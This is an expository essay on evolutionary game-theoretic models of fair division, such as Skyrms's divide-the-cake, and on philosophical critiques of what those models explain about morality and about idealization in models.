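Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely observe what people knew when they changed their behaviour. The economists Timothy Conley and Christopher Udry came close in a 2010 study of pineapple farmers in Ghana. Pineapple was a new crop there, and farmers were unsure how much fertilizer to use. Conley and Udry asked each farmer who they discussed farming with, then tracked how much fertilizer those contacts used and what they earned. Farmers moved towards the fertilizer use of contacts who had done surprisingly well. The researchers found no such effect for an established crop that farmers already knew how to grow. This is strong field evidence for success-based learning, but the results of using fertilizer depend mainly on soil and weather, whereas in a game, what works for one person may stop working once others copy it.

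Peyton Young and Mary Burke examined a practice closer to a convention. In Illinois, many landowners let tenants farm their land for a share of the harvest. Soil quality varies from farm to farm, so separate bargains should produce many different shares. Young and Burke reported in 2001 that nearly all contracts instead used one of three simple divisions: half each, three-fifths to two-fifths, or two-thirds to one-third. Equal division was usual in the north of the state, while tenants in the south, where the soil is poorer, generally kept more than half.

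Young and Burke reproduced this pattern with a model in which landowners and tenants care about both their income and the local custom. Such models predict that neighbours will tend to share a convention while distant regions differ, and the Illinois contracts fit that prediction. But the data record only which contracts farmers had, not how they came to adopt them. The same pattern could result if farmers copied prosperous neighbours, followed the majority, or feared that an unusual demand would seem unfair.

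## The evolution of fair division: a model and its critics

When two people have to share something that neither has a better claim to, most people would call an equal split fair. In the 1990s the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that a model from evolutionary game theory could begin to explain why people divide things this way. Philosophers have argued about the model ever since, mainly over what mix of strategies a population starts with, who meets whom, and how people learn.

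### Dividing a cake

In divide-the-cake, two players each demand a share of a cake without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) reports that people who play this game in experiments always split the cake equally.

Rational choice alone does not explain why people divide the cake equally. If Ann expects Bob to demand 90% of the cake, her best reply is to demand 10%, and his best reply to that is 90%. The same reasoning applies to any pair of demands that exactly uses up the cake, so every such pair is a Nash equilibrium. Having the players agree on a division before they know which share will be theirs does not single out the equal split either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone with an even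 chance of getting 90% or 10% expects half the cake on average, and the same is true of any other division.

Skyrms instead imagined a large population whose members meet at random, with each demand spreading or declining according to the replicator equation. With a cake of ten slices, he found that about 62% of starting populations evolve until everyone demands five. Alexander and Skyrms later ran this version from 100,000 random starting points:

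| Final state | Runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8,801 |
| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | 38 |

In the most common unfair state, two-thirds of the population demand four slices and one-third demand six. Those who demand four always get them, while those who demand six succeed in two encounters out of three, so both average four slices. The number of slices makes little difference to the main result, since between 57% and 63% of starting points led to fair division in the versions that Alexander and Skyrms simulated.

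Demanding half is the only single demand that is an ESS. If everyone demanded less, a newcomer could claim the part of the cake that nobody was taking. If everyone demanded more, nobody would get anything, and a newcomer who demanded less could do better. But the unfair mixtures are also stable because, as with Hawks and Doves, each type does better when it is rarer. The 62% figure, like the percentages from the signalling simulations, depends on treating every starting population as equally likely. Alexander and Skyrms themselves thought that this result alone fell somewhat short as an explanation.

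### Why a little correlation favours fairness

A version with only three demands makes it easier to see what keeps an unfair mixture in place. Modest players demand 1/3 of the cake, fair players 1/2 and greedy players 2/3:

| | Against modest | Against fair | Against greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest player earns | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A fair player earns | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A greedy player earns | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

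Suppose half the population is greedy and half is modest. A modest player always gets 1/3. A greedy player gets 2/3 from modest partners and nothing from greedy ones, which also averages 1/3. A fair newcomer gets 1/2 from modest partners and nothing from greedy ones, an average of only 1/4, so fair players cannot invade. The mixture also wastes a third of the cake on average, because two greedy players lose all of it in a quarter of encounters and two modest players leave a third of it in another quarter.

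Now let players meet their own kind more often than chance would predict, to the degree given by the correlation coefficient ε. Greedy players waste more of their encounters on each other, so their numbers fall until they again average 1/3. This happens when half their encounters are with modest players, or (1 − ε)m = 1/2, where m is the share of modest players. A rare fair player meets modest players just as often as a greedy player does, and also meets other fair players with probability ε. Both kinds of partner leave her with half the cake, so she averages

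½(½ + ε) = ¼ + ε/2.

This is more than 1/3 if ε is greater than 1/6. The result fits the diagrams in the Stanford Encyclopedia, in which the unfair state still attracts some populations when ε is 0.1 but has almost disappeared at 0.2.

The same calculation shows why a correlation of 0.2 is also enough when there are more than three demands. If modest players demand a fraction d of the cake and greedy players demand the rest, fair players can invade once ε exceeds 2d − d/(1 − d). This threshold is 0.13 for the mixture of fours and sixes, and at most 0.172 for any d.

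### Mistakes and neighbours

Random experiments can also help a population escape from an unfair state. In 1993 Peyton Young showed that if people try random demands rarely enough, the population will spend nearly all its time at fair division in the very long run. Alexander and Skyrms doubted that this explains much, because the wait could be extremely long. In a population of 10,000 at the mixture of fours and sixes, about 3,333 people demand six. Demanding five yields more than demanding four only if fewer than 2,000 people demand six, so 1,334 of those 3,333 would have to try five at the same time. If each person experimented in one round out of a hundred, only about 33 of them would experiment in a typical round.

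Fair division evolves much faster when players interact only with their neighbours than it does under the replicator dynamics. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square lattice, where each divided ten dimes with each of eight neighbours. Players then copied their most successful neighbour if that neighbour had earned more. Fair division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 rounds on average, compared with 46 under the replicator dynamics. In every run that failed, fewer than 17 of the 10,000 players began by demanding five dimes.

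Alexander and Skyrms varied the neighbours and the copying rule separately to find out which made the difference. With fixed neighbours, fair division won 99.7% of the time, whether players copied the best neighbour or copied successful neighbours in proportion to their success. When players got new random neighbours each round, it won only 68% to 70% of the time under the same two rules.

Fair division spreads on the lattice at the edges of groups of fair players. A fair player just behind a straight border has eight fair neighbours and earns 40 dimes. Across the border, a player who demands six gets nothing from the three fair players she faces, and earns only 30 even if her other five neighbours all demand four. The fair players at the border so have no reason to copy her, and she will copy them. A player who demands nine can do better at first, earning 45 dimes from five neighbours who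 demand one. All her neighbours then copy her, but players who demand nine get nothing from each other, and the fair players soon regain the lost ground.

Neighbours who copy one another come to make the same demands, so the lattice produces the correlation that Skyrms had earlier assumed. It also makes fair division far more likely than among strangers. This strengthens the explanation only if people were ever in a similar situation.

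### When greedy players avoid each other

Skyrms's model is meant to explain a tendency to demand half without describing the psychology behind it. D'Arms, Batterman and Górny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, accepted that an explanation of human behaviour can leave out such details, but only if the details do not matter. They proposed three criteria for judging explanations of this kind:

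- **Representative:** people must have faced situations with the structure of the game often enough while the behaviour was evolving.
- **Robust:** the model must give the same result for a range of starting populations and other conditions.
- **Flexible:** different psychological mechanisms must be able to produce the behaviour, and the model must be able to describe different processes, such as inheritance, teaching or reasoning.

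D'Arms and colleagues doubted that the game, taken literally, is representative. People seldom divide a windfall with a referee who confiscates it if they demand too much. The game looks more common if failure to agree means spoiled food, a costly fight or a missed chance to work together. But people in these situations usually know one another and have some choice of partner, so they do not meet at random. In *Reply to critics*, Skyrms (1999) argued that the game has quite general significance for social exchange and is at least as important as the Prisoner's Dilemma for a theory of the social contract.

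Their main objection concerns correlation. If children inherit or learn their parents' demands and later deal with people raised nearby, they will tend to meet others who make the same demand. If people instead work out what to demand, they have no general reason to do as their neighbours do. Among modest people, for instance, the best demand is 2/3. Greedy players who can recognize one another should also avoid one another, because they get nothing when they meet.

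D'Arms and colleagues tested this in a finite population. Their computer program draws one player at random, then draws a partner for that player, and continues until everyone has a partner. The total payoff of each type determines its share of the next round, in which the population is the same size as before. Each type has its own correlation coefficient, which can be negative. At −0.2, for example, a greedy player meets other greedy players a fifth less often than chance would predict. With no correlation, and with 0.2 for everyone, the model closely reproduced Skyrms's results. Other settings did not:

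| Fair players | Greedy players | Effect on the unfair mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Seek each other (0.2) | Meet at random | It attracts some populations again |
| Seek each other (0.2) | Avoid each other (−0.2) | Its basin of attraction is about 67% larger than in the row above |
| As above, but at a cost | As above, but at a cost | Its basin is about 13% larger again |

The earlier calculation helps explain these results. When every type had a correlation of 0.2, greedy players met each other so often that modest players made up 62.5% of the unfair mixture. A fair newcomer therefore met many partners who would leave her half the cake, and earned 0.35. If only fair players seek each other out, the mixture is again half modest and half greedy, and the newcomer earns 0.30, less than the 1/3 everyone else earns. She would need a correlation above 1/3 to invade, twice the original threshold. If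 greedy players also avoid each other, they make up 62.5% of the mixture, and a newcomer who meets the other types in proportion to their numbers earns only 0.25.

The cost in the last row represents the effort of searching for a partner and the risk of not finding one. It rises as the partners a player wants become scarcer, so it is highest for fair players when they are rare and most need each other.

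These percentages are rough estimates, and D'Arms and colleagues chose the strength of correlation without measuring how people find partners. Their qualitative point does not depend on the exact values. The freedom to drop defectors kept cooperation high in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, but modest players in divide-the-cake have no reason to drop greedy ones, because they get 1/3 of the cake whoever their partner is. Greedy players can therefore find willing partners as long as there are enough modest players.

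In *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice*, Alexander replied to D'Arms and colleagues with a spatial model of the game. This works against the complaint that Skyrms had assumed correlation without giving it a source, since players on a lattice can meet their own kind without recognizing them or seeking them out. But the model does not show what would happen if greedy players could move away from each other. Players on the lattice have to bargain with their neighbors, as people in a small settlement might, whereas traders who travel between towns can look for modest customers.

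The philosopher Neil Tennant raised a separate problem in *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* (1999), arguing that genetics leads to very different results. For example, suppose that people with two copies of one allele are modest, those with two copies of another are greedy, and those with one of each are fair. Half the children of two fair parents will then be modest or greedy, so a population of fair players cannot last even one generation. This objection has little force against a cultural reading of the model, in which people acquire their demands from others.

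### Does it matter which game people play?

Robustness analysis means changing a model's assumptions one after another to see whether its result survives. Levy, in *Evolutionary Models and the Normative Significance of Stability*, distinguishes changes to the make-up of the population, such as how many players are greedy at the start, from changes to the structure of the model, such as who meets whom or how players learn. With a correlation of 0.2 for everyone, fair division survives almost any change to the population's make-up, but D'Arms and colleagues showed that it does not survive every change to the model's structure.

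A more radical change is to replace the game. In 1999 the philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that fairness might evolve in one game but not in another that represents it equally well. Under the replicator dynamics with random encounters, fair division usually evolves in divide-the-cake, but cooperation always disappears in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both games are models of fair behaviour, a modeller seems able to get either result by choosing the game.

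Ernst (2005), in *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, argued that this objection can be met, but only by first working out which games are about fairness. Ernst proposed that such a game must have a fair outcome, that this outcome must be Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, and that rational players must also be able to end up with an unfair outcome. The Prisoner's Dilemma, divide-the-cake and the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone, all qualify. Matching Pennies does not, because one player always wins what the other loses. An explanation of fairness would then be robust if the same mechanism favoured the fair outcome throughout this class of games.

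This is a reasonable way to make the debate more precise, but the conditions are too weak. Every division that uses up the whole cake is Pareto efficient, because one player can get more only if the other gets less. Ernst was therefore wrong to write that the equal split is the only Pareto efficient outcome of a bargaining game. Efficiency can't distinguish a fair division from a 90–10 split, so anyone who applies the conditions must already know which outcome is fair.

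Correlation is Ernst's best candidate for a mechanism that works in all these games, but he accepted that sophisticated players would often behave as D'Arms and colleagues described, with the greediest trying to avoid each other. He considered spatial structure less promising because he thought it was largely irrelevant to cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. That claim is too strong, since cooperators survived on Nowak and May's lattice at some payoffs. Interaction with neighbours strongly favours fairness in divide-the-cake, but its effect on cooperation varies.

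A result that holds in many models may still be false of the world. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized robustness analysis as an attempt to confirm claims without observations. If every model shares the same false assumption, their agreement may come from that assumption. In *Robustness Analysis* (2006), the philosopher Michael Weisberg replied that comparing models can identify the feature responsible for a result. Here, the comparison supports the conditional claim that fair division will tend to evolve if people who make the same demand meet often enough. Finding out whether people did meet in this way requires historical and anthropological evidence rather than further simulations.

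### Levy's critique

In *Game Theory, Indirect Modeling and the Origins of Morality* (2011), Levy questioned two assumptions that the replicator model and the lattice share. The first is that the players' situations are identical. The cake has no history, neither player helped to make it, and neither is hungrier than the other. Many real norms of distribution, including egalitarian ones, take account of who contributed, who is in need and what people will do with their shares. Even if we could fully explain why people split a windfall equally, we might therefore learn little about how they came to divide a harvest or an inheritance.

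The second assumption is that people learn only from success. Levy cites evidence that people also acquire norms by copying particular people, such as parents and elders, and through conformity. Alexander had found that populations tended strongly towards equal division across several kinds of network and several learning rules, but all of those rules involved copying successful players.

Levy did not run simulations with other rules but thought it unlikely that fair division would survive them. A calculation for the lattice supports this in one case, where players conform to the majority of their neighbours. Suppose a group of fair players has a straight border with a region where everyone demands four dimes. A player just across the border has three fair neighbours and five who demand four. She earns 32 dimes and her fair neighbours each earn 40, so she will become fair if she copies success.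 If she copies the majority, she will go on demanding four, and fairness will not spread past the border. If people learned mainly from leaders, the outcome would depend on what a few leaders happened to demand.

Modellers can reply that every inquiry has to start somewhere and that they can add other kinds of learning later. Levy agrees, but adds that anyone who makes this defence should be modest about what the early models explain. The choice of learning rule matters because the models portray norms as evolving by something like natural selection on the grounds that successful behaviour spreads. If norms change mainly through conformity or pressure from above, that picture is wrong, however many details modellers add.

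Levy thinks some modellers are optimistic because they mistake internal progress for target-oriented progress. Internal progress improves our understanding of a model's imagined population. Target-oriented progress improves our understanding of the real one, by adding causes that make a difference there or by showing that the omitted causes do not matter. Replacing a fixed ε with a lattice made the model more detailed and showed how correlation could arise. Levy counts this as real progress, but only internal progress, because nobody had checked whether people learn to share by copying those who bargain successfully. The two kinds are easy to confuse because in both a simple model becomes more complex and looks more realistic.

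In reply to earlier critics, Skyrms cited experiments to support the claim that evolutionary models explain observed behaviour better than rational choice models do. That is an advantage over a theory on which any division is as good as another. But Levy's objection concerns how people came to split a cake equally, and correctly predicting that they will do so does not settle that question.

### Visible groups and unequal division

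Members of Skyrms's population cannot tell one another apart before they make their demands, although real people often can, by sex, skin colour, accent or clothing. In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), Cailin O'Connor examined populations of two groups in which people can tell who belongs to which group. They can then demand different amounts from their own group and from the other. Unequal division between the groups becomes a common outcome, even when they do not differ in strength, skill or need.

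The three-demand game shows why. Suppose that everyone in group A demands 2/3 from members of group B, who demand 1/3 in return. A member of B who tried demanding 1/2 would get nothing, because the demands would add up to more than the whole cake. A member of A who demanded 1/2 would get it, but she already gets 2/3. Nobody gains by changing, so the arrangement is stable, and so is its mirror image, in which B gets the larger share. Fair division is also stable, but it is now one of three possible conventions between the groups. With ten slices, the groups can settle on nine divisions that leave both sides with something, and eight of these are unequal. (How often each one evolves depends on its basin of attraction.)

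Correlation does much less to remove this kind of inequality. In the undivided population, fair players could invade because they earned more than 1/3 by meeting each other. In group A, a fair newcomer earns 1/2 whether her partner in group B is fair or modest. The other members of A earn 2/3, so she does worse than they do however often she meets other fair players.

Once people can see who belongs to which group, unequal division between the groups also wastes none of the cake, because one side takes 2/3 and the other 1/3 in every encounter between them. They use group membership to decide who gives way, as players use ownership in the strategy "Hawk if owner, Dove if intruder". In the mixture of greedy and modest players, by contrast, a third of the cake is lost and the greedy do no better than the modest.

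A group's size can affect whether it ends up with the larger or the smaller share. If a minority makes up a tenth of the population and people meet at random, nine in ten of a minority member's encounters are with the majority, while only one in ten of a majority member's encounters is with the minority. Minority members therefore learn faster how to deal with the other group. Suppose the possible demands are four, five and six slices, and at first a third of each group makes each demand of the other. Demanding four then yields 4 slices, demanding five yields 3.3 on average, and demanding six yields 2. The minority soon learns to demand four, and the majority's best reply is six. Learning quickly can also help the minority, because if nearly everyone starts out demanding four, its members will be the first to discover that demanding six yields more.

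Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young had found a similar effect in a 2001 model of players who carry meaningless tags and remember what players with each tag have demanded. One tagged group could dominate the other purely by chance. Fair division was still the most likely state in the very long run, but unequal arrangements could last so long that this hardly mattered.

These models of inequity use the same symmetrical cake as Skyrms's model and also assume that people adjust their demands to what has worked before, so Levy's objections apply to them too. The models weaken the claim that fairness is the expected outcome, though they are not direct evidence of how any real inequality arose. Skyrms and Alexander gave good reasons to expect equal division among neighbours who cannot, or do not, treat one another differently by group. When group membership is visible, the same kind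 of learning can just as well lead to a stable custom under which one group always gets more, and people who share equally within their own group may follow such a custom with everyone else.

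## Does explaining behaviour explain morality?

Suppose Skyrms is right that people came to split windfalls equally because those who demanded half did better than those who did not. That would explain why people demand half, but not why they think a greedy person has done something wrong. Skyrms described his result as perhaps the beginning of an explanation of "our concept of justice". Several philosophers replied that having this concept involves more than a habit of demanding half, so the dispute is about what needs to be explained.

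Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, distinguished a tendency to behave in a certain way from a special attitude towards people who behave otherwise. If a greedy newcomer appears among fair players, she gets nothing and her strategy dies out. But the model gives the others no reason to resent her. To them she is like anyone else whose interests conflict with theirs, such as a rival who reaches a fruit tree first. Kitcher thought it important to show that behaviour in line with our sense of justice can evolve, but he denied that this accounts for the "superstructure of concepts and principles" that people use to judge such behaviour.

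The modellers' own definition of moral norms includes part of this superstructure. *Evolution of Moral Norms* (Harms and Skyrms 2007) counts both the rules that people follow and the rules that we feel people ought to follow, even when they don't. A population in which everyone demands half has a rule that people follow, but the model does not represent what anyone feels others ought to do.

### Conduct without guilt

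In *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?*, D'Arms (2000) objected that evolutionary explanations of morality tend to include very little about what morality is. The objection appeared in a collection whose editor had not set a firm definition of morality. According to *Evolutionary Origins of Morality*, Metapsychology's review of the collection, Skyrms wrote about fairness while Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson wrote about psychological altruism.

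Altruism, in the behavioural sense, means helping others to one's own disadvantage. Volkov (2026) remarks in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* that bees do this but are presumably not moral. D'Arms argued that one plausible conception of morality ties it to sanctions, such as punishment and guilt. On this conception, only some evolutionary explanations can shed light on morality, and D'Arms concluded that Skyrms's model does not.

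D'Arms also argued that the model makes guilt unnecessary. Greedy demands fail among fair players, so "recognition of the lost returns should suffice" to stop people from making them. Real moral norms depend on much more than recognizing lost returns, which counts against the model as an explanation of those norms.

Whether the model makes guilt superfluous depends on how one reads the equation. If payoffs measure reproductive success, it does not. Animals that eat leave more offspring, but hunger still makes them eat. Similarly, guilt could make people demand only half, while payoffs explain why a tendency to feel guilt spread. The model would then omit guilt but imply nothing false about it. However, philosophers usually apply the model to learning. In that case, people demand half because greedier demands have failed, and they need no guilt to keep them fair. If guilt does keep them fair,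 the model's account of their behaviour is false as well as incomplete.

The two accounts also predict different behaviour. Suppose someone who is used to fair partners starts meeting modest ones, who settle for a third of the cake. If she learns only from success, she will eventually take two-thirds. If greed makes her feel guilty, she may go on taking half. Volkov's everyday example is paying in a café when one could leave without paying.

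### People who follow the rules without moral motives

Alexander, who had built many of these models himself, went further in his 2007 book *The Structural Evolution of Morality*, claiming that any such model could always be read in purely behavioural terms. *Modeling Morality* (Veit 2019) explains his distinction between conforming to morality "thinly" and "thickly". Someone who gives to the poor only to improve her reputation conforms thinly, because she does what morality asks. To conform thickly, she would also need enough of the beliefs, intentions and desires that make an action moral. Alexander wanted to know "why people really punish", but an evolutionary game model tracks only how common each strategy is, and calling a strategy "punish" does not specify a motive.

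Volkov imagines people who behave exactly as we do in moral matters but have no moral motives. Every morning they recite their rules, such as to punish anyone who does not share equally, even when punishing leaves them worse off, and to stop sharing if the people around them have stopped and are doing better. They follow these rules only because this serves their interests. Any model that fits our behaviour fits theirs equally well, so a good fit cannot show that moral motives evolved.

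Volkov takes Alexander to mean that no evolutionary game model can adequately represent morality in the thick sense. In Veit's account, Alexander is more hopeful and thinks the models can help explain morality if researchers combine them with experimental psychology and the theory of bounded rationality, which describes how people decide with limited time and information. Game theory identifies the behaviour that serves people best in the long run, and psychology identifies the motives that produce it.

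Alexander suggests that moral rules work as shortcuts. Most people whose neighbour's dog barks at night never consider poisoning it, so they do not have to weigh the consequences. This gives moral feelings and principles a function, which answers D'Arms's point about superfluous guilt. But the suggestion is a psychological hypothesis that the games do not test.

### Putting anger into a model

Volkov tries to answer the objections by first choosing a definition of morality. He adopts the philosopher Jesse Prinz's emotionism, the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. Like many psychologists, he defines an emotion by what triggers it and what it inclines a person to do. Unfair treatment, for example, triggers anger, which inclines people to make the offender behave differently. An emotion defined this way influences behaviour without determining it. People forced by a dictatorship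 to inform on their neighbours may still be moral if they feel guilty and want to stop.

His model places 200 individuals on a network, where each starts with about six neighbours and plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with them. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 2 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator 1. Some individuals are capable of anger and others are not. When a partner defects against someone capable of anger, that person's payoff falls. If she cooperated, she may also punish the defector, which takes 2 from the defector and 0.5 from herself but gives her some satisfaction. The more satisfying punishment is, the more likely she is to punish. In one set of simulations, anger lowered the payoff by 1 and the satisfaction was worth 2:

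| Cooperator who meets a defector | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Not capable of anger | 1 | 4 |
| Angry but does not punish | 0 | 4 |
| Angry and punishes | 1.5 | 2 |

A defector who expects punishment more than half the time would do better to cooperate and earn 3.

In each round, some individuals reconsider whether to cooperate, based on which choice has earned high payoffs. Those capable of anger start defecting only if the gain exceeds their aversion to defection, which equals the amount that anger subtracts from their payoff. A smaller number may also change type, after comparing the average payoffs of neighbours with and without the capacity for anger. Volkov says this second change represents natural selection rather than learning.

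He ran each set of simulations 100 times for 10,000 rounds. With the payoffs in the table, cooperators of both types persisted together. When he reduced the satisfaction to 1.5 and the aversion to 0.1, cooperators persisted together with defectors. Everyone in this second population was capable of anger, so it is completely moral by Volkov's definition despite its defectors, whereas the first population is not, although its members cooperate. These conclusions sound odd because the definition is based on motives instead of conduct.

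### How far the reply succeeds

The model shows how to represent a motive separately from the act it encourages, but it does much less to explain why anger evolved. Without the feelings, a cooperator who punishes a defector would earn 0.5, less than the 1 earned by a cooperator who does nothing. She earns 1.5 only because the satisfaction of revenge adds 2 to her payoff. Volkov does not describe a separate measure of reproductive success, so this satisfaction apparently helps anger spread just as extra offspring would. Yet he says the real puzzle about moral emotions is how they persisted when they often lead people to act against their own interests. Counting the pleasure of revenge as a benefit assumes part of the answer to that puzzle.

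The model also lacks the attitude Kitcher wanted explained. Its individuals suffer when a partner defects against them, even if they are defecting themselves, and they do not react to how their neighbours treat one another. Their anger at a partner's defection could be resentment of unfairness or equally annoyance at losing.

Volkov admits that his sketch is "woefully bad" as a serious model of anger, and he sets aside how far its results depend on the numbers he chose. He offers it as a counterexample to the claim that nobody can model any interesting conception of morality.

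Volkov also considers the objection that an amoral psychopath could learn to follow the same rules as someone capable of anger. He replies that on a purely behavioural reading, the part of the model that represents anger corresponds to nothing in the world. This reply is unconvincing, because people without moral motives could also punish some of the time and wait for a large gain before changing their behaviour. His argument that a behavioural reading would become less natural as models of emotion became more detailed is more persuasive.

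Volkov's definition of anger gives him a stronger reply. If anger is just a trigger and a tendency to act, then anyone who has both is capable of anger, whatever it feels like to them. Critics may reject this definition, but then they disagree with him about emotions, not evolutionary game theory. He concedes that the models are of little help to someone who thinks what moral emotions feel like matters most.

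Critics such as Kitcher and Levy doubt that the models' assumptions fit the conditions in which morality emerged. Volkov leaves this empirical objection for future work.

### Combining models with other evidence

A modeller can also explain a moral emotion without putting it into the model. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, accepts that evolutionary models address behaviour and not psychology. Psychology affects reproductive success only through behaviour. If a model shows that altruism would spread, any psychological trait that causes altruism would spread too, but the model does not show which trait that is.

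O'Connor therefore recommends starting with a trait that psychologists have studied, such as guilt, and finding out what it makes people do. A modeller can then examine when that behaviour would evolve and return to the evidence to refine the model. Some of this evidence concerns whether the trait evolved biologically. Sociopaths, for example, reason and learn well but seem to lack a normal capacity for guilt, which suggests that guilt is not entirely learned. O'Connor has little interest in separating truly moral behaviour from similar behaviour in other animals. To apply this approach to punishment, psychologists would first have to establish that people punish out of anger, and a model could then help explain why such anger spread.

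Veit defends the models as contributions to a larger body of evidence. He points out that Alexander studied cooperation, trust, fairness and retribution, each in five kinds of model, from the replicator dynamics to networks whose connections change. Each of the 20 models reveals little about the real world on its own, but Veit thinks that together they support the claim that the structure of a society strongly affects how morality evolves. In his view, critics who reject such partial results hold on to a "faulty ideal of a complete explanation".

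He uses an example from the philosophers Rosenberg and Linquist to show how evidence can correct a model. According to a popular story, humans began to cooperate when they hunted large animals together, as in the stag hunt. But the evidence suggests that people would have got more food by gathering, so big-game hunting did not have the payoffs of a stag hunt. Rosenberg and Linquist proposed that shared childcare had those payoffs instead.

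Veit has a good answer to people who dismiss a model merely because it leaves things out. But Kitcher and D'Arms object that the models explain something other than morality, and 20 models of conduct contain no more information about resentment than one does. The models can help explain morality only when combined with evidence about motives, which Veit also wants.

### Would a more accurate model help?

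Kitcher thought missing attitudes were a less serious problem than the idealizations in divide-the-cake. He asked why a strong animal would give way to the referee who confiscates the cake, and why a referee powerful enough to enforce the rules would not take everything. He suggested that our ancestors more often faced conflicts between unequal animals that could form alliances. If three animals have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, the strongest can beat either of the others alone but not both together.

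An animal's success would then depend on who was willing to side with it, and therefore on how its behaviour looked to onlookers. A weak animal might benefit from accepting poor offers if this made it a popular partner. For instance, it would get more food by taking a quarter of the yield from six joint efforts than by taking half from two. A model could include alliances and onlookers, though Kitcher expected the mathematics to be messy.

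A model that represented only conduct would not explain why people think greed is wrong, even if its payoffs, networks or learning rules were more accurate. The modeller would first have to specify which attitude needs explaining, so D'Arms's demand for a definition of morality addresses an unclear question. His point about guilt also concerns an idealization if people in the model stay fair only because greed has failed.

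Kitcher's two concerns are also connected. If onlookers resent greedy individuals and refuse to form alliances with them, resentment changes the payoff for greed. A model that leaves out resentment may get the payoffs wrong, so even someone who wants to explain only fair conduct may need to include moral attitudes.

### Are the values hidden in the model?

Another objection is that evolutionary explanations of norms covertly assume values. No conclusion about what people ought to do follows from facts alone, so a model that seems to show why a norm is binding must already contain a value judgement. Alexander replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the models do have a normative element, because they assume that people with limited rationality pursue their own interests as best they can, but that this assumption is explicit.

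A simpler reply is that we can explain why people regard a norm as binding without showing that it is binding. In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2009) presents evolutionary analysis as a way to ask how norms could have evolved, not as a guide to what anyone should do.

The charge is more serious for the conclusion of Alexander's 2007 book. He argued that morality is objective, though relative to the structure of society, because following its principles serves people's long-term interests. Veit objects that a norm's usefulness depends on what people want and does not show that the norm is objectively correct. In the unequal conventions that O'Connor studied, for example, accepting the smaller share is in a disadvantaged person's interest as long as everyone else follows the custom, but that does not make the custom just.

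## Do the models explain by describing causes?

Even when philosophers agree on what a model should explain, they disagree about how it can do so with false assumptions. Fisher's argument, for example, accounts for even sex ratios by assuming an infinite, randomly mating population, which does not exist. On the most common view, a model explains something only if it correctly represents the causes that made a difference to it. Michael Strevens, who has developed this view in detail, wrote in 2009 that no causal account of explanation "allows non-veridical models to explain". In 2011, David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed the stricter rule that the dependencies between a model's variables must match causal relations between the parts of the real system. Rice (2013) quotes these philosophers in *Moving Beyond Causes* but argues that optimality and game models often explain in another way.

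### Three kinds of idealization

Defenders of the causal view must show that a model's false assumptions leave the important causes intact. How they can show this depends on why the modeller made the assumptions, and *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg 2007) distinguishes three sorts of reason. In Galilean idealization, the modeller simplifies a problem enough to solve it and expects to correct the simplifications later. In minimalist idealization, the modeller includes only the core causes of a phenomenon and does not plan to add the rest. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several incompatible models because no single one serves all their purposes. *Idealization* (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg 2014) concludes that idealization is not a unified concept and that each type needs its own justification.

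The same assumption can be a different kind of idealization depending on why a modeller makes it. One modeller may give the Hawk-Dove game an infinite population because finite ones are hard to calculate. This is a Galilean idealization, which the Moran process eventually corrected. Another may assume an infinite population because they think luck has nothing to do with why Hawks and Doves coexist. This is a minimalist idealization, and this modeller would not want the Moran process even if the calculation were easy. Biologists who study contests also use both the Hawk-Dove game, in which animals differ in whether they attack, and the war of attrition, in which they differ in how long they persist, without expecting to merge the two models.

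Fisher's assumption of random mating looks Galilean in hindsight, since Hamilton replaced it for species whose sons mate where they hatch. The philosopher Ernan McMullin argued in 1985 that such corrections can vindicate the original model by showing that its result did not depend on the false assumption. For fig wasps the result did depend on it, since correcting the assumption changed the predicted sex ratio. On a minimalist reading, Fisher's model isolates the cause of even sex ratios in species that mate widely, where random mating is close enough to the truth, and fig wasps fall outside its scope.

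### False assumptions as signs of irrelevance

Strevens's account is Weisberg's main example of minimalist idealization. Boyle's law states that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. Theorists often explain it by assuming that gas molecules never collide with one another. They do collide, but at low pressure the gas behaves as if they did not. Strevens holds that theorists use the false assumption to indicate that collisions make no difference. An idealized model therefore combines a correct description of the causes that make a difference with falsehoods about everything else.

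To find out whether a cause makes a difference, Strevens starts with a correct causal model from which the phenomenon follows and removes the cause. If the phenomenon no longer follows, the cause mattered. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober proposed a similar test in 2002, which Rice (2018) discusses in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. They call an idealization harmless if correcting it would hardly change the predicted value. The Hawk-Dove game with V = 6 and C = 10, which predicts 60% Hawks, does poorly on this test:

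| False assumption | Correction | Share of Hawks |
|---|---|---|
| The population is infinite | 1,000 animals | 60.1% |
| Encounters are random | A correlation of 0.1 | 49% |
| Offspring copy their parent | Two alleles, and only heterozygotes are Hawks | 50% |
| Only the game affects reproduction | Doves reproduce faster by one unit of payoff | 40% |

Whether an assumption is harmless depends on the question. Only the infinite population is harmless when explaining the figure of 60%, but all four assumptions are harmless if a biologist wants to know why neither type eliminates the other, because Hawks and Doves coexist in every row. Harmlessness also depends on how far the truth is from the assumption, since a correlation of 0.375 would eliminate the Hawks.

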